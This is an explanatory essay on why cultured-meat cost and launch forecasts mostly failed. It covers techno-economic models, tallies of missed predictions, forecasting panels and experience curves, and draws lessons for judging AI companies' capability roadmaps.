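# What failed cultured-meat cost forecasts teach about trusting AI lab roadmaps

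## What a cost forecast, a cost analysis and an AI roadmap each claim

Cultured meat, also called cultivated, cell-based or lab-grown meat, is meat that producers grow from animal cells in tanks. Between about 2010 and 2022, startups, investors and advocates repeatedly said it would soon reach price parity, the point at which it costs no more than the ordinary meat it is meant to replace. It missed most of the forecast dates that have passed. AI companies now make public statements, usually called roadmaps, about which capabilities they expect or aim to have and when. The cultured-meat record may help readers decide how far to trust these roadmaps, but a startup's promise of cheap chicken, an engineer's cost model of a factory and an AI company's target date are different kinds of claim, and they go wrong in different ways.

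The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) reports that investment in cultured meat has dried up, and attributes this to high costs, slow regulation, wary consumers and the difficulty of turning a laboratory process into an industrial one. AI, by contrast, is moving quickly. METR, a group that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

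### From a cell sample to a product

Production starts with a cell line, a stock of cells that a company can keep multiplying. Technicians take cells from a live animal or slaughterhouse tissue, separate them, grow more and freeze them in vials as a cell bank. Ordinary muscle cells stop dividing after 50 to 80 doublings, so companies look for lines that divide without limit because of a chance mutation or gene editing. All of this adds little to the cost of a kilogram of meat. The Unjournal's *Workshop*, a background page for a 2026 meeting of cost modellers, gives the example of a $200,000 cell bank that supports 10,000 batches of one tonne each, which works out to two cents per kilogram.

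Growth medium, the liquid of sugars, amino acids, salts and proteins that feeds the cells, costs far more. The Unjournal puts it at 40 to 70% of total production cost. Some of the proteins are growth factors, which signal cells to divide. They are very expensive in research quantities, and early analyses treated them as the main obstacle. Yaman, who worked in the industry for several years, worries more about amino acids in *Is Cultivated Meat For Real?*. A company can breed cells that need less growth factor, but no engineering will let a cell do without amino acids, because the protein in the meat is made of them.

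Workers move the multiplying cells into larger and larger vessels, usually about ten times the volume at each step, ending in a production bioreactor, a tank that controls temperature, oxygen and sterility. A bacterium can divide in 20 minutes, while an animal cell takes a day or more, so one stray microbe can take over a batch. Animal cells also lack a rigid wall, so the hard stirring and bubbling that would bring them more oxygen can tear them apart. *Scale-Up Economics for Cultured Meat* (Humbird, 2020) pointed out that, for such reasons, nobody at the time grew animal cells in tanks larger than 25 cubic metres, whereas industrial fermentation uses tanks of 200 to 1,000 cubic metres. Bioreactors and buildings make up another 15 to 35% of cost, according to The Unjournal's figures. The same page cites a 2024 survey in which cultured-meat companies lost 11.2% of their batches to contamination,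 compared with about 3.2% at commercial drug plants.

At harvest, a centrifuge removes most of the liquid and leaves wet cell mass, which is cells with the water inside them. Most cost studies price the material at this stage. A food company still has to shape it, either by blending it with plant protein and pressing it into nuggets or mince, or by growing it on an edible scaffold to imitate a cut of meat. Prices per kilogram may therefore refer to different products. A price of $14 for pure cells implies a very different cell cost from a price of $14 for a half-plant blend, and neither is a shop price. Humbird estimated that cell mass at $25 per kilogram would sell for $50 or more in a supermarket.

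### How a cost analysis arrives at a price

A techno-economic analysis, or TEA, is an engineering model of a plant that adds up equipment, inputs, labour and finance to give a cost per unit of product. The method is older than cultured meat. Humbird, Davis and colleagues used it in *Process Design and Economics for Biochemical Conversion of Lignocellulosic Biomass to Ethanol* (2011) to model a plant that turns maize stalks and leaves into fuel. They drew the process as a flow diagram, simulated the material and energy passing through each step, and used those flows to work out the number and size of the machines the plant needs. They took equipment prices from vendor quotes and cost databases. After adding installation, contingency and running costs, they solved for the selling price at which the plant earns exactly the return its investors require.

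For the finance, Humbird (2021), in *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat*, used a shortcut that works like a mortgage payment:

yearly charge = total investment × *i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)^−*n*)

*i* is the yearly return on the investment, and *n* is the number of years over which the plant must pay for itself. At 7.5% over ten years, the yearly charge is about 15% of the investment.

A hypothetical plant shows how the parts fit together. Its equipment costs $40 million. Installation, pipework, buildings and engineers' fees bring the total to $200 million, five times as much. Spread over ten years at 7.5%, that comes to $29.1 million a year. The plant's twenty tanks each hold 20,000 litres and run 50 batches a year. Each litre of a batch yields 100 grams of wet cell mass, for a total of 2 million kilograms a year. Medium costs $1 per litre, and labour, power and maintenance cost $12 million a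 year. The first row of the table gives the result, and the other rows change one or more assumptions.

| Assumptions | Capital per kg | Medium per kg | Labour, power, upkeep per kg | Total per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $14.6 | $10.0 | $6.0 | $30.6 |
| Payback over 20 years | $9.8 | $10.0 | $6.0 | $25.8 |
| Medium at $0.50 per litre | $14.6 | $5.0 | $6.0 | $25.6 |
| Yield of 50 grams per litre | $29.1 | $20.0 | $12.0 | $61.1 |
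| 20 years, $0.50 medium, 200 grams per litre | $4.9 | $2.5 | $3.0 | $10.4 |

Yield matters most, because the owner pays the same to build, fill and staff the tanks however much they produce. The last row, where three changes cut the cost by two thirds, is the most doubtful. Its arithmetic is correct, but the result is meaningful only if cells can live at 200 grams per litre in such a tank. Humbird calculates that growth in a 20-cubic-metre tank of this kind stalls at about 110 grams per litre, as ammonia and carbon dioxide build up. Denser cultures also tend to need richer medium, so The Unjournal warns that a modeller who combines the cheapest medium with the highest density may be counting savings that no plant could achieve together.

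Competent people can reach very different cost estimates by using different inputs. *Nutrient recovery in cultured meat systems* reports published estimates for cultured meat from $2 to $400,000 per kilogram. Ethanol estimates also differed, though by less. Humbird and colleagues took a price of $3.40 per gallon from a study their own laboratory had helped produce and replaced three of its inputs (feedstock price, enzyme cost and indirect capital costs) with those in the laboratory's 2008 model. The result was $2.50, close to that model's $2.43.

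Humbird holds that a responsible cost model may be off by a factor of two but not by a factor of ten, and only within its assumptions. For fuels already on the market, the record is decent. Humbird and colleagues list a modelled cost of $1.54 per gallon for maize ethanol beside a market figure of $1.53, and $2.55 beside $2.15 for soy biodiesel. They concede that those modellers could look at real plants and adjust. Nobody modelling cultured meat has been able to do this. Yaman objects to the pessimists that a cost model can more easily show that a route exists than that none does, since the modeller may have missed a different kind of bioreactor or a larger cell. That seems right, but whoever proposes the new route still has to cost it.

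### The plant that has been built many times before

Most TEAs describe what engineers call an "nth plant", a mature plant built when several others like it are already running and their owners have made the expensive mistakes. Humbird and colleagues explain that they used this convention to compare research advances, because the costs peculiar to a first plant would have obscured the differences. *Technology Case Study* (Davis, Olcay and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of jet fuel from crop waste, lists what the convention leaves out: unplanned shutdowns, running below capacity, spare or oversized equipment, and lenders who want a higher return.

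Suppose the invented plant above is the first of its kind, its investors want 15% instead of 7.5%, and it runs at 60% of capacity. The same cells then cost about $53 per kilogram instead of $31, even though the biology hasn't changed. Some developers told Humbird that capital costs matter only for the first plant, because later ones will be financed cheaply. Humbird replied that lenders offer such terms only after the first plant has succeeded.

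Input prices can depend on the same assumption. Humbird priced amino acids as if a cultured-meat industry producing 100,000 tonnes a year were already buying them, but guessed in the same report that the world was then producing between one and ten kilograms of cultured meat a year. So even a sceptical analysis may describe an industry that does not exist yet. A mature-plant cost gives the price once *n* plants are running, but not when that will be or who will pay for the early ones.

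### Target, prediction, conditional estimate, trend

A target is something a person or company is trying to reach. Humbird proposes a target for cultured meat of about $25 per kilogram of wet cell mass, as the threshold for displacing a measurable amount of ordinary meat. Humbird does not claim that anyone will reach it. OpenAI's targets are an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Missing a target does not make it false, but if a company keeps missing its targets, outsiders have good reason to discount the next one.

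A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and events can prove it wrong. Yaman predicts that full replicas of meat, at scale and at a competitive price, will not be feasible in the short term. An invented example for AI is "By the end of 2028, AI will do any job that a person can do from a laptop."

Conditional estimates hold only if their assumptions come true. The best-known low figure for cultured meat, $5.66 per kilogram, is conditional. As *Entomoculture* recounts, the Dutch consultancy CE Delft and the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to animal farming, started from about $149 and reached that figure by changing the assumed cell density, run time, cell volume and price of proteins. A conditional estimate in an AI roadmap might read: "If spending on computing power keeps growing at its recent rate and electricity does not run short, a model will manage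 a month-long research project by 2028." Critics of either estimate have to dispute its conditions. If those conditions are never met, the estimate is neither right nor wrong, which benefits whoever published it.

An extrapolated trend extends a line through past data. Humbird found that some entrepreneurs and investors had drawn such a line from the price of the 2013 demonstration burger to a projection published two years later, and concluded that the cost of growing cells had fallen by a factor of 100,000. Only the first point was a price anyone had paid. METR's data are firmer because each point comes from testing a working model. METR estimates that its task lengths double about every 3.6 months. Starting from 27 hours, that rate leads to tasks of a full working month by around September 2027, assuming that whatever drove the past doublings continues to drive them.

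People change a claim's type as they repeat it. A conditional estimate becomes a prediction when someone quotes the number without the "if", and a target becomes a prediction when a headline writer replaces "aims to" with "will". A claim that uses "could", such as "AGI could arrive by 2027", fits none of the four types because no outcome would contradict it.

### What an AI roadmap contains

A roadmap usually gives a capability and a year or range of years, and often the computing capacity the company plans to build. It seldom has anything like the table above, with inputs a reader could adjust to see how the date changes.

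The capability is often artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ enough to shift a date by years. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels instead. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they placed that year's ChatGPT one level lower, as "emerging" AGI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the term and writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. One model could meet OpenAI's definition but not Amodei's,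 so a date for AGI means little without a definition.

Outsiders have to judge these statements without most of the evidence. They can test the models a company releases and read its own safety reports, but they do not normally see its unreleased models, its failed training runs or its records of how much research AI already does in-house. Outsiders had the same problem with cultured meat. When Harsini, Frohlich and Swartz (2025), in *Optimizing cultivated meat techno-economics*, asked companies for data, many hesitated to share growth rates or medium use, though some would share simpler facts such as cell size. According to the Good Food Institute's *Statement addressing TEA analyses*, CE Delft got company figures under confidentiality agreements, so readers could not check the data behind its results.

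Sceptics of cultured meat could work around the companies' secrecy, because an engineer with no access to any company can still calculate how much sugar and oxygen a kilogram of cells needs. Humbird did the analysis largely that way, from public literature on drug manufacture. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for how much computing power it takes to produce an AI system that can do competent research. But anyone can try a released AI model on the day it comes out, whereas cultured meat was not in the shops for most of the decade in which people forecast its price.

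## The record of public predictions about cultured meat

In the early 1930s Winston Churchill predicted that within fifty years people would grow a chicken's breast or wing without the rest of the bird. Fifty years later nobody had done so, and people kept naming new dates. In 2013 the journalist Alexis Madrigal collected these dates in a table. He did so, according to The Dish's *The Latest In Hamburger Technology, Ctd* (2013), because whenever a test-tube burger made the news, dozens of writers got an expert to say when the meat would reach the shops, and the dates seemed just far enough away that nobody would check.

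Eight years later Madrigal, Sinduja Rangarajan, Tom Philpott and Allison Esperanza, all of the magazine Mother Jones, published a chart of 186 public predictions, most of them from cultured-meat companies. In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan (2021) added 11 from a charity evaluator's files and 76 found during a project for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, bringing the total to 273.

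### Ten right, eighty wrong

By January 2022, 90 of the predictions that cultured meat would be on the market had come due. Dullaghan scored 10 as right and 80 as wrong, and all 80 of those overestimated how much cultured meat would be on sale. All three predictions of price parity that had come due by September 2021 were also wrong.

Even the first company to sell cultured meat had missed its own launch dates. In February 2018 Josh Tetrick of the San Francisco startup Just, now Eat Just, said its first cultured meat would go on sale at the end of that year. In March 2019 the company promised a chicken nugget in Asia "sometime this year". In December 2020 it correctly said that sales would start that week. On 19 December a private members' club in Singapore served its nuggets, made of roughly 70% cultured chicken, for about $17, at a loss to the company.

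The ten successes are weaker than they look. Dullaghan lists nine of them, and three are statements that a product was "at least" some number of years away, which would have been correct even if nobody had ever sold one. A fourth is Eat Just's announcement about the same week. The other five are real forecasts, but they count as successes only because of the Singapore nugget. In one, Bruce Friedrich of the Good Food Institute (GFI) said in March 2018 that products would be "available at a high price within two to three years". In another, Mark Post, the Dutch scientist behind the 2013 demonstration burger, forecast in 2014 that there would be a "commercially viable" product within seven years. It is debatable whether a nugget sold at a loss is commercially viable. Dullaghan's organisation asked volunteers in Singapore to buy some in 2021. By then the club claimed to offer ten takeaway portions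 a week, at Thursday lunch, and the volunteer who tried twice to order them got none.

Every missed prediction was too optimistic, but that is weak evidence of a bias toward optimism. Most of the predictions say "within five years" or something like it, and such a claim is wrong only if the product arrives later than predicted. The share of predictions that came true is better evidence. Forecasters whose dates are as likely to be too late as too early should be right about half the time, and these forecasters were right 11% of the time.

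### Dates that fell between 2022 and 2026

When Dullaghan first published, 113 predictions of market arrival were still open. Most were about a particular company or a meat other than chicken, so the Singapore nugget couldn't settle them. All but 18 were for no more than five years ahead. Dullaghan's post has no tally later than January 2022, but the general outcome is clear from what companies later sold.

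In early 2022, Mother Jones' *Food for Thought There Will Be Blood* (2022) reported that several startups were vowing to bring products to market that year if regulators approved them. The first American approvals came in 2023, and a few restaurants put cultured chicken on the menu. By February 2024 they had all stopped, as had those in Singapore, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Want to sample lab grown meat?* (2024). Sales picked up again in 2025, when two more startups, Wildtype and Mission Barns, began selling salmon and pork products in the United States. GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) counts more than 140 cultured-meat companies, of which seven had clearance to sell a product. So at most a handful of companies can have met a launch date between 2022 and 2025. Some of the others have closed, including SCiFi Foods, which was developing a burger of beef cells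 and plant protein and shut down in 2024 without approval.

Predictions about price have done worse. Most of those still open in 2021 put price parity between 2024 and 2031. In July 2026, *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) reported that the consultancy Arthur D. Little saw cultured meat "edging closer" to parity, so the earliest of those dates had passed without it. In February 2017, Post expected most companies to be selling small-scale, somewhat expensive products by 2020 or 2021, and expected prices that the general public would accept by 2023 to 2025. In late 2025, *Culture Wars* (Mother Jones, 2025) still described cultured meat as something seen only at a handful of high-end restaurants, although GFI records a first sale in an American shop that year.

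### How much the count can bear

Dullaghan did not search systematically and says the collection is probably not representative. Many of the predictions are so vague that it is hard to call them right or wrong with confidence. Dullaghan thinks interpreting them differently would change the totals, though not by a factor of ten. Few forecasters gave a probability, so nobody can tell whether "within five years" meant nearly certain or slightly more likely than not.

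The record depends heavily on who assigns the due dates, as shown by the copy of Madrigal's 2013 table in Nag on the Lake's *When Will We Eat Hamburgers Grown in Test Tubes?* (2013). When Jason Matheny of the research charity New Harvest said "five to 10 years" in 2010, Madrigal entered the far end, 2020. When Post said "10 to 20 years" in 2011, Madrigal entered the near end, 2021. Post's estimate also assumed unlimited funding, and Post added that at the current pace "it's going to take forever". The table gives that remark a due date of 2111. Dullaghan likewise counts as a miss the scientist Paul Kosnik's 2006 statement that processed meat was attainable in five years "if funding is available". If the funding never came, events did not refute that estimate.

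The eighty missed predictions are also not independent evidence. Post and Matheny account for eight of the twenty entries in Madrigal's table, and everyone in the field was reading the same few results. A single error, such as misjudging how fast the cost of growth medium would fall, could have made dozens of the predicted dates wrong.

Readers of Dullaghan's post also objected that the pandemic had closed laboratories and restaurants, and that about half of the predictions had dates in 2020 or later. This probably explains some misses, but not Just's promises for 2018 and 2019. Another objection was that the post doesn't compare cultured meat with any other technology. A former cultured-meat scientist suspected that forecasts in other difficult technologies, even successful ones such as spaceflight, had fared no better. This matters a good deal for applying the result to AI, because if rocket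 makers and biofuel companies miss their dates about as often, the 11% reflects how people generally forecast their own products rather than anything specific to cultured meat.

### Money, silence and hope

Dullaghan and the commenters suggest three mechanisms that could produce such lopsided errors, and none of them requires anyone to lie.

Startups need money and staff before they have a product. Dullaghan argues that they may have to be optimistic in public to attract either, so we should expect most of these dates to be too early. An investor can't easily check whether one founder's forecast of three years is more realistic than a rival's forecast of fifteen, but a venture fund usually has to return its investors' money in about a decade, so the founder who says fifteen probably won't get funded. Failing to raise money can end a company. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat’s casualties*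 (2026) quotes the founders of SCiFi Foods, who could not raise the capital to bring their burger to market and "ran out of time". The historian Ben Wurgaft, quoted in Slashdot's *Behind the hype of lab grown meat*, said in 2017 that much of what happened in the field was "done for the sake of PR". The heads of AI companies also make forecasts while raising money.

Selection can produce the same pattern even if everyone is honest. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term technology, compared it to publication bias because people who think a technology is impossible or irrelevant don't answer journalists' questions about it, and people who expect it to take very long are reluctant to give a number. Suppose a product will arrive in 15 years, and a hundred experts hold private guesses spread evenly between 5 and 25 years. Their average guess is right. But if only those who expect the product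 within 10 years start companies or talk to reporters, the public record will consist of 25 sincere predictions that are all too early.

The third mechanism is hope. One commenter pointed out that many people who work on cultured meat regard factory farming as a moral catastrophe, so they especially want the alternative to arrive soon. Outsiders have trouble telling this hope from salesmanship. In The Counter's *Lab-grown meat is supposed to be inevitable* (2021), Paul Wood, a former drug-company executive, wonders whether GFI was disingenuous or naive when it used a favourable cost study to argue for public money.

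Private forecasts would help to show whether the errors came from the need for money, selection or hope. If a founder publicly predicts three years but the company's internal plan allows seven, the need for money is the likelier cause. If the two agree, the founder believes the date. A test for selection would need a group chosen in advance, such as everyone who has published on large-scale cell culture, and a forecast from every member, including those who never talk to the press. If their average date was much later than the public average, the silence of the pessimists would explain much of the error. If hope played a part, forecasts would differ between people with the same knowledge and financial stake but different feelings about farm animals. An engineer who sells tanks to both drug firms and meat startups would make a good comparison with a founder who is a committed vegan.

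Nobody has run these tests properly, but some partial evidence exists. In August 2013, around the time of the public tasting of the first burger, Post thought commercial production could begin within twenty years. By 2014 the estimate was seven years. The change might reflect the needs of someone building a company, but the burger had also just worked, which is a fair reason to become more hopeful. One reader of Dullaghan's post admitted losing a bet that cultured meat would be in grocery stores by then. People who bet their own money on a date generally believe it, so at least some of the optimism was sincere.

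Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers on the accuracy of their forecasts, allows a rough comparison between founders and people who have no company to fund. In January 2017 it opened the question *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017). Users gave this a 73% chance, and the Singapore club served cultured meat twelve days before the end of 2020. The question was easier to satisfy than the targets most founders set themselves, since any restaurant and any company would count.

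Metaculus users' price forecasts also seem to have been too early. In the Metaculus question *When will a restaurant first serve clean-meat products containing ≥20% clean meat* (2019), they forecast when a restaurant would sell such a product for $3 per 100 grams or less ("clean meat" is an older name for cultured meat). Their median date was June 2024, and they gave a 75% chance that it would happen by September 2026. Metaculus still lists the question as unresolved. For dishes of at least 80% cultured meat, the median in Metaculus' *When will a restaurant first serve clean-meat products containing ≥80% clean meat* is January 2027. These forecasters were volunteers, so a need to raise money can't directly explain their errors. They may have trusted the companies' figures, or people who forecast cultured meat may tend to want it.

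The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, has come closest to testing for selection. Before a workshop in May 2026, it asked all the participants, including company staff, academics and advocates, to estimate the cost of producing a kilogram of cultured chicken cells in 2036. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026) reports that their estimates differed by a factor of four or more, and that each person was fairly sure of their own. The Unjournal held back the individual figures so that participants could revise them first. Once published, the figures will show whether company staff expect lower costs than the other participants do, although people who attend a workshop on cultured meat are already a selected group.

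### A paid panel

Dullaghan and a colleague, Linch Zhang, had meanwhile tried to get forecasts that avoided some of these pressures. For *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, which Rethink Priorities published in March 2022, they paid five highly ranked Metaculus forecasters and one cultured-meat scientist to spend 15 hours each on 29 questions. The panelists worked in October and November 2021 and could not see one another's answers.

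The main questions were about tonnes sold rather than shop prices, which Dullaghan and Zhang distrusted because a company with enough venture capital can sell small amounts at a loss, as Eat Just had done. A product counted only if more than 51% of it was cultured cells. All the forecasts applied only if no "transformative AI" arrived first. The table gives the panel's combined probability that sales in some twelve-month period would pass each threshold.

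| Cultured meat sold in 12 months | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 tonnes | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| Over 1 million tonnes | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| Over 10 million tonnes | not asked | 3% | 18% |
| Over 50 million tonnes | not asked | not asked | 9% |

The world produces about 545 million tonnes of conventional meat and seafood a year, and American companies made between 90,000 and 180,000 tonnes of plant-based meat in 2020. The panel thought it slightly more likely than not that cultured meat would fail to match that American plant-based output by 2051. It put the probability of reaching 100,000 tonnes by 2031 at 15%, or 6% if the meat also had to sell for under $10 per kilogram wholesale. Consultancies such as McKinsey had projected far higher production.

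These percentages conceal a good deal of disagreement. On the volume questions, the highest and lowest answers were on average 48 percentage points apart. One member gave 92% to 100,000 tonnes by 2051, barring difficulties on the scale of nuclear fusion. Another was pessimistic because of the problems set out in Humbird's cost study. To combine the answers, Rethink Priorities turned each probability *p* into odds and took their geometric mean:

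*o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*₆)^(1/6)

It then converted the pooled odds back into a probability. Suppose two members say 40% and four say 3%. A simple average is about 15%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 8%, because it gives more weight to answers near zero. Many forecasters prefer it for that reason, since someone who says 3% instead of 15% may know something the others don't. But a reader who sees only the 8% can't tell that a third of the panel put the chance at 40%.

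### Was the panel too pessimistic?

The Unjournal published two evaluations of the panel's work in September 2025. In *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, Manheim (2025) found the method sound but limited, and the conclusions misleading. The panel had only six members, and they had no chance to discuss and revise their answers, a step that usually improves forecasts. Two of the six put the probability of sales above 50 million tonnes by 2051 at more than 40%, although the published figure was 9%.

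Manheim also objected that the published report did not make clear that the cost studies' results were conditional, or that the highest figures reflected ingredient prices at the time. Some panel members did treat the studies as predictions. One thought it at least 50% likely that the studies were "broadly correct" and lowered other estimates to match. The criticism is fair, but it applies less to Humbird's main estimate, which already assumed amino acids at the prices a large future industry would pay.

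The panel's materials also contained mistakes. Manheim noticed that a reference table overstated one study's price for a growth factor a thousandfold, making it appear about 3,000 times Humbird's figure instead of about three times. Dullaghan agreed that it looked like a typo and thought it might have influenced the answers a little. Rethink Priorities had itself acknowledged a different mistake, which was including expensive proteins in a question about amino acids. Neither error is likely to have changed the volume forecasts much. Members who expected cheap growth medium did not forecast significantly higher sales than those who didn't, though the panel was so small that only a strong link would have been detectable.

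The other evaluator, a biologist who works in the field, thought the forecasts were out of date. Seinkmane (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, pointed out that regulators had since approved at least eight products, that companies were claiming costs below $20 per kilogram, and that total funding had passed $3 billion. Seinkmane conceded that the cost claims came from interested parties. Zhang had said in 2021 that credible costs below $100 per kilogram would be a reason for more optimism, and the companies' claims would meet that standard if they are credible. Funding has since fallen. According to GFI, cultured-meat companies raised $139 million in 2024 and $73.9 million in 2025.

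Manheim's larger complaint was that the panel considered only mass-market meat. A new product often starts as a luxury, as electric cars did, and gets cheaper as sales grow. A company selling foie gras at $100 per kilogram can make a profit on sales far below 100,000 tonnes. Manheim agreed with the panel in expecting sales to stay below 100,000 tonnes in 2031, but called its 46% for 2051 far too low. That view rested partly on new factories, including one belonging to Believer Meats, which was defunct by June 2026, according to *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats* (Harvey, 2026). Manheim also believed that the panel's report had led donors to cut their funding for cultured meat. If so, a pessimistic forecast can help bring about the result it predicts.

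None of the panel's questions has reached its deadline. The earliest deadlines fall at the end of 2031, and only a success could settle a question sooner. Production is still far below the volume thresholds. The largest cultured-meat plant in operation, run by the Australian company Vow in Sydney, holds 35,000 litres. Manheim reports that Vow says it can make over a tonne a week. A tonne a week is 52 tonnes a year, and the panel's lowest threshold is about 1,900 times that. The panel looks too cautious on one lesser question. It gave a 52% chance that more than 250 senior researchers and doctoral students would be working on cultured meat in 2036, but Seinkmane believes the field had passed that number by 2025.

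## Prototype prices, cost curves and tastings: what startups and investors showed

Besides giving dates, startups published the price of their latest prototype. Investors drew charts of falling costs, and a few guests tasted the meat. All of this was evidence, but usually not enough to support the forecasts.

### The first burger

After a Dutch government project on cultured meat ended without a product, Mark Post and Peter Verstrate, who later founded Mosa Meat, could not persuade anyone to pay for more research. Then Google co-founder Sergey Brin contacted them. In *Peter Verstrate*, Witte (2025) quotes Verstrate as saying that Brin advised them to stop publishing photographs of scientists with petri dishes and "make a product and eat it while the world watches", whatever it cost.

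Technicians grew about 20,000 small strips of muscle for a 142-gram patty. Three technicians spent about three months on it, according to Quartz's *In four years the price of lab-grown meat has fallen by 96%*. Two tasters ate the patty in front of the press in London in August 2013. It had cost €250,000, or about €1.76 million per kilogram.

The burger proved that cow muscle cells grown outside a cow could become something people could fry and eat. Its €250,000 price was very weak evidence of what cultured meat has to cost, because a research group had made a single burger by hand, using a growth medium designed for medical laboratories, where, as Verstrate says, money hardly matters. A second burger would probably have been cheaper even if nobody had learned anything from the first. Critics were therefore wrong to cite the price as a sign that the idea was hopeless, but using it as a baseline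 later made companies' cost reductions look more impressive than they were.

### Memphis Meats' shrinking price

Fortune (2016) reported that Memphis Meats, the San Francisco startup now called Upside Foods, was spending $18,000 to grow a pound of beef. That October its chief executive, Uma Valeti, flew to New York with cultured chicken for two guests, including Bruce Friedrich of GFI. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, Friedrich (2026) recalls that Valeti brought as much as he could afford, half a nugget each, and guesses that the meal cost about $15,000.

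The published prices then fell quickly. In reports that all seem to date from 2017, Quartz put the company's chicken at just under $6,000 a pound, Food Dive put it at $3,800, and AgFunderNews' *Cultured Meat Will Cost Startups $150m-$370m* cited a Wall Street Journal figure of $2,400. The differences may reflect progress or different ways of counting costs. A cost per pound can cover only the medium or also include wages and rent, so readers can't compare the figures without knowing what each one covers.

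Food Dive reported that a Memphis Meats scientist told an industry conference in Las Vegas that the company expected to sell to high-end restaurants by 2019 and hoped to match grocery prices, about $3 to $4 a pound, by 2021. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* includes a March 2018 press report in which the company still gave the same dates.

This would not have looked absurd to someone extrapolating from the company's prices, but there were only two, one for beef and one for chicken, and both came from laboratory work. The drop from $18,000 to $2,400 in roughly a year and a half was 7.5-fold. Reaching $3.50 would take another 690-fold drop, or about five more years at the same pace, which means hitting the target in 2022, only a year or so late. Extrapolating this way assumes that whatever made the first savings possible, such as buying cheaper ingredients and wasting less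 of them, would keep working in factories that nobody had designed.

Investors seem to have found the plan persuasive. Steve Jurvetson, whose firm led a $17 million investment in Memphis Meats, had spent almost five years looking at meat alternatives. He said in the World Economic Forum's *This company is growing meat in a lab* (2017) that no other company had made a convincing case that it could reach "a price point and a scale" that would matter to the industry.

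Upside made its forecast conditional on funding at least once. AgFunderNews quotes one of the company's analysts as saying that a product would reach the market by 2021 as long as ample funding was available. WIRED reported in 2023 that Upside had raised more than $600 million, over a fifth of all the money invested in cultured meat by the end of 2022. A large part of this arrived only in 2022, so one could argue that the condition was not met in time. Still, few companies in the field have had a better chance to show what money could do. Upside had nothing on sale in 2021 and made its first sale, in a restaurant, in July 2023.

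### How to draw a cost curve

The most detailed forecast of this kind came from RethinkX, a think tank that studies how new technologies displace old ones. Tubb and Seba (2019) predicted in *Rethinking Food and Agriculture 2020-2030* that ground beef grown from cells would go on sale in 2022, cost $10 per kilogram between 2023 and 2025, and match the price of ordinary ground beef in 2025 or 2026. They also predicted that by 2030 it would cost a third as much as beef from cows, and the American cattle industry would be effectively bankrupt.

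Tubb and Seba based their curves on a common pattern in manufacturing called the experience curve. Each time the total amount of a product ever made doubles, the cost of making one more unit falls by a fixed percentage:

*C* = *C*₀ × (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*b*)

*C*₀ is the cost after a total of *x*₀ units have been made, *C* is the cost after *x* units, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*). If that fraction is 20%, ten doublings cut the cost to about a ninth of its starting level.

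The formula contains output but no dates, so a forecaster has to assume how fast output will grow. For a new food, that depends on its price. Tubb and Seba describe this loop for milk proteins made by microbes, where demand drives production and production drives down cost. But if the first product is too expensive to sell in quantity, output doesn't double and the cost doesn't fall.

Nobody was selling cultured meat in 2019, so Tubb and Seba had no cost curve to extend. They built one from the price of the growth medium, which they thought made up 80 to 90% of the marginal cost, the cost of producing each additional kilogram. They combined an analysis by GFI with their own forecast for precision fermentation, in which engineered microbes produce proteins such as growth factors. They projected that the medium's price would fall by a factor of about 4,000, from $400 per litre to less than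 ten cents by 2030.

Production experience alone could hardly cut costs that much. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a 4,000-fold fall takes 37 doublings. An industry that had made one kilogram would have to reach a total of about 150 million tonnes, more than a quarter of the meat and seafood the world now produces in a year. Tubb and Seba expected much of the saving to come instead from replacing pharmaceutical ingredients with food-grade ones, and from other industries' use of precision fermentation. This part of the forecast has held up well. Bambridge-Sutton reports that, according to Arthur D. Little, medium costs have fallen toward €0.20 per litre, four years before the RethinkX deadline.

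The price of the meat did not follow. One reason is that marginal cost leaves out the cost of building the plant. In the invented plant from the first section, cells cost $30.60 per kilogram and would still cost $20.60 if the medium were free. Tubb and Seba knew that companies also had to develop better cell lines, design larger tanks and learn to give the meat structure. They wrote that little was known about the cost of solving these problems and that they expected investment to solve them. For precision fermentation, they went further and called scale-up "possible/inevitable" if tanks of 100,000 litres were feasible, with capital as the main or only barrier. Microbes grow in tanks that large, but Humbird found no animal cells growing in tanks above 25,000 litres.

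Tubb and Seba called the curves in their RethinkX forecast a "first pass" based on limited data and warned that the timing might shift by "a handful of years". That leeway would allow parity to arrive as late as about 2030, but their claim that cultured beef would be on sale in 2022 was wrong.

Jim Mellon, co-founder of Agronomics, a London-listed company that invests in cultured meat, named a book *Moo's Law* after Moore's Law, the long-running trend of computer chips getting more powerful as they get cheaper. Around 2021, Mellon and Chow made what they called "back of an envelope" predictions in the article *Lab-grown meat*. Products grown from cells would reach "griddle parity", their term for price parity, in maybe five years, and half of the world's meat would come from plants or cells within ten. They also expected BlueNalu, a seafood startup in their portfolio, to be in the American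 market by the end of the year they wrote the article, but the first American approvals of any cultured meat came in 2023.

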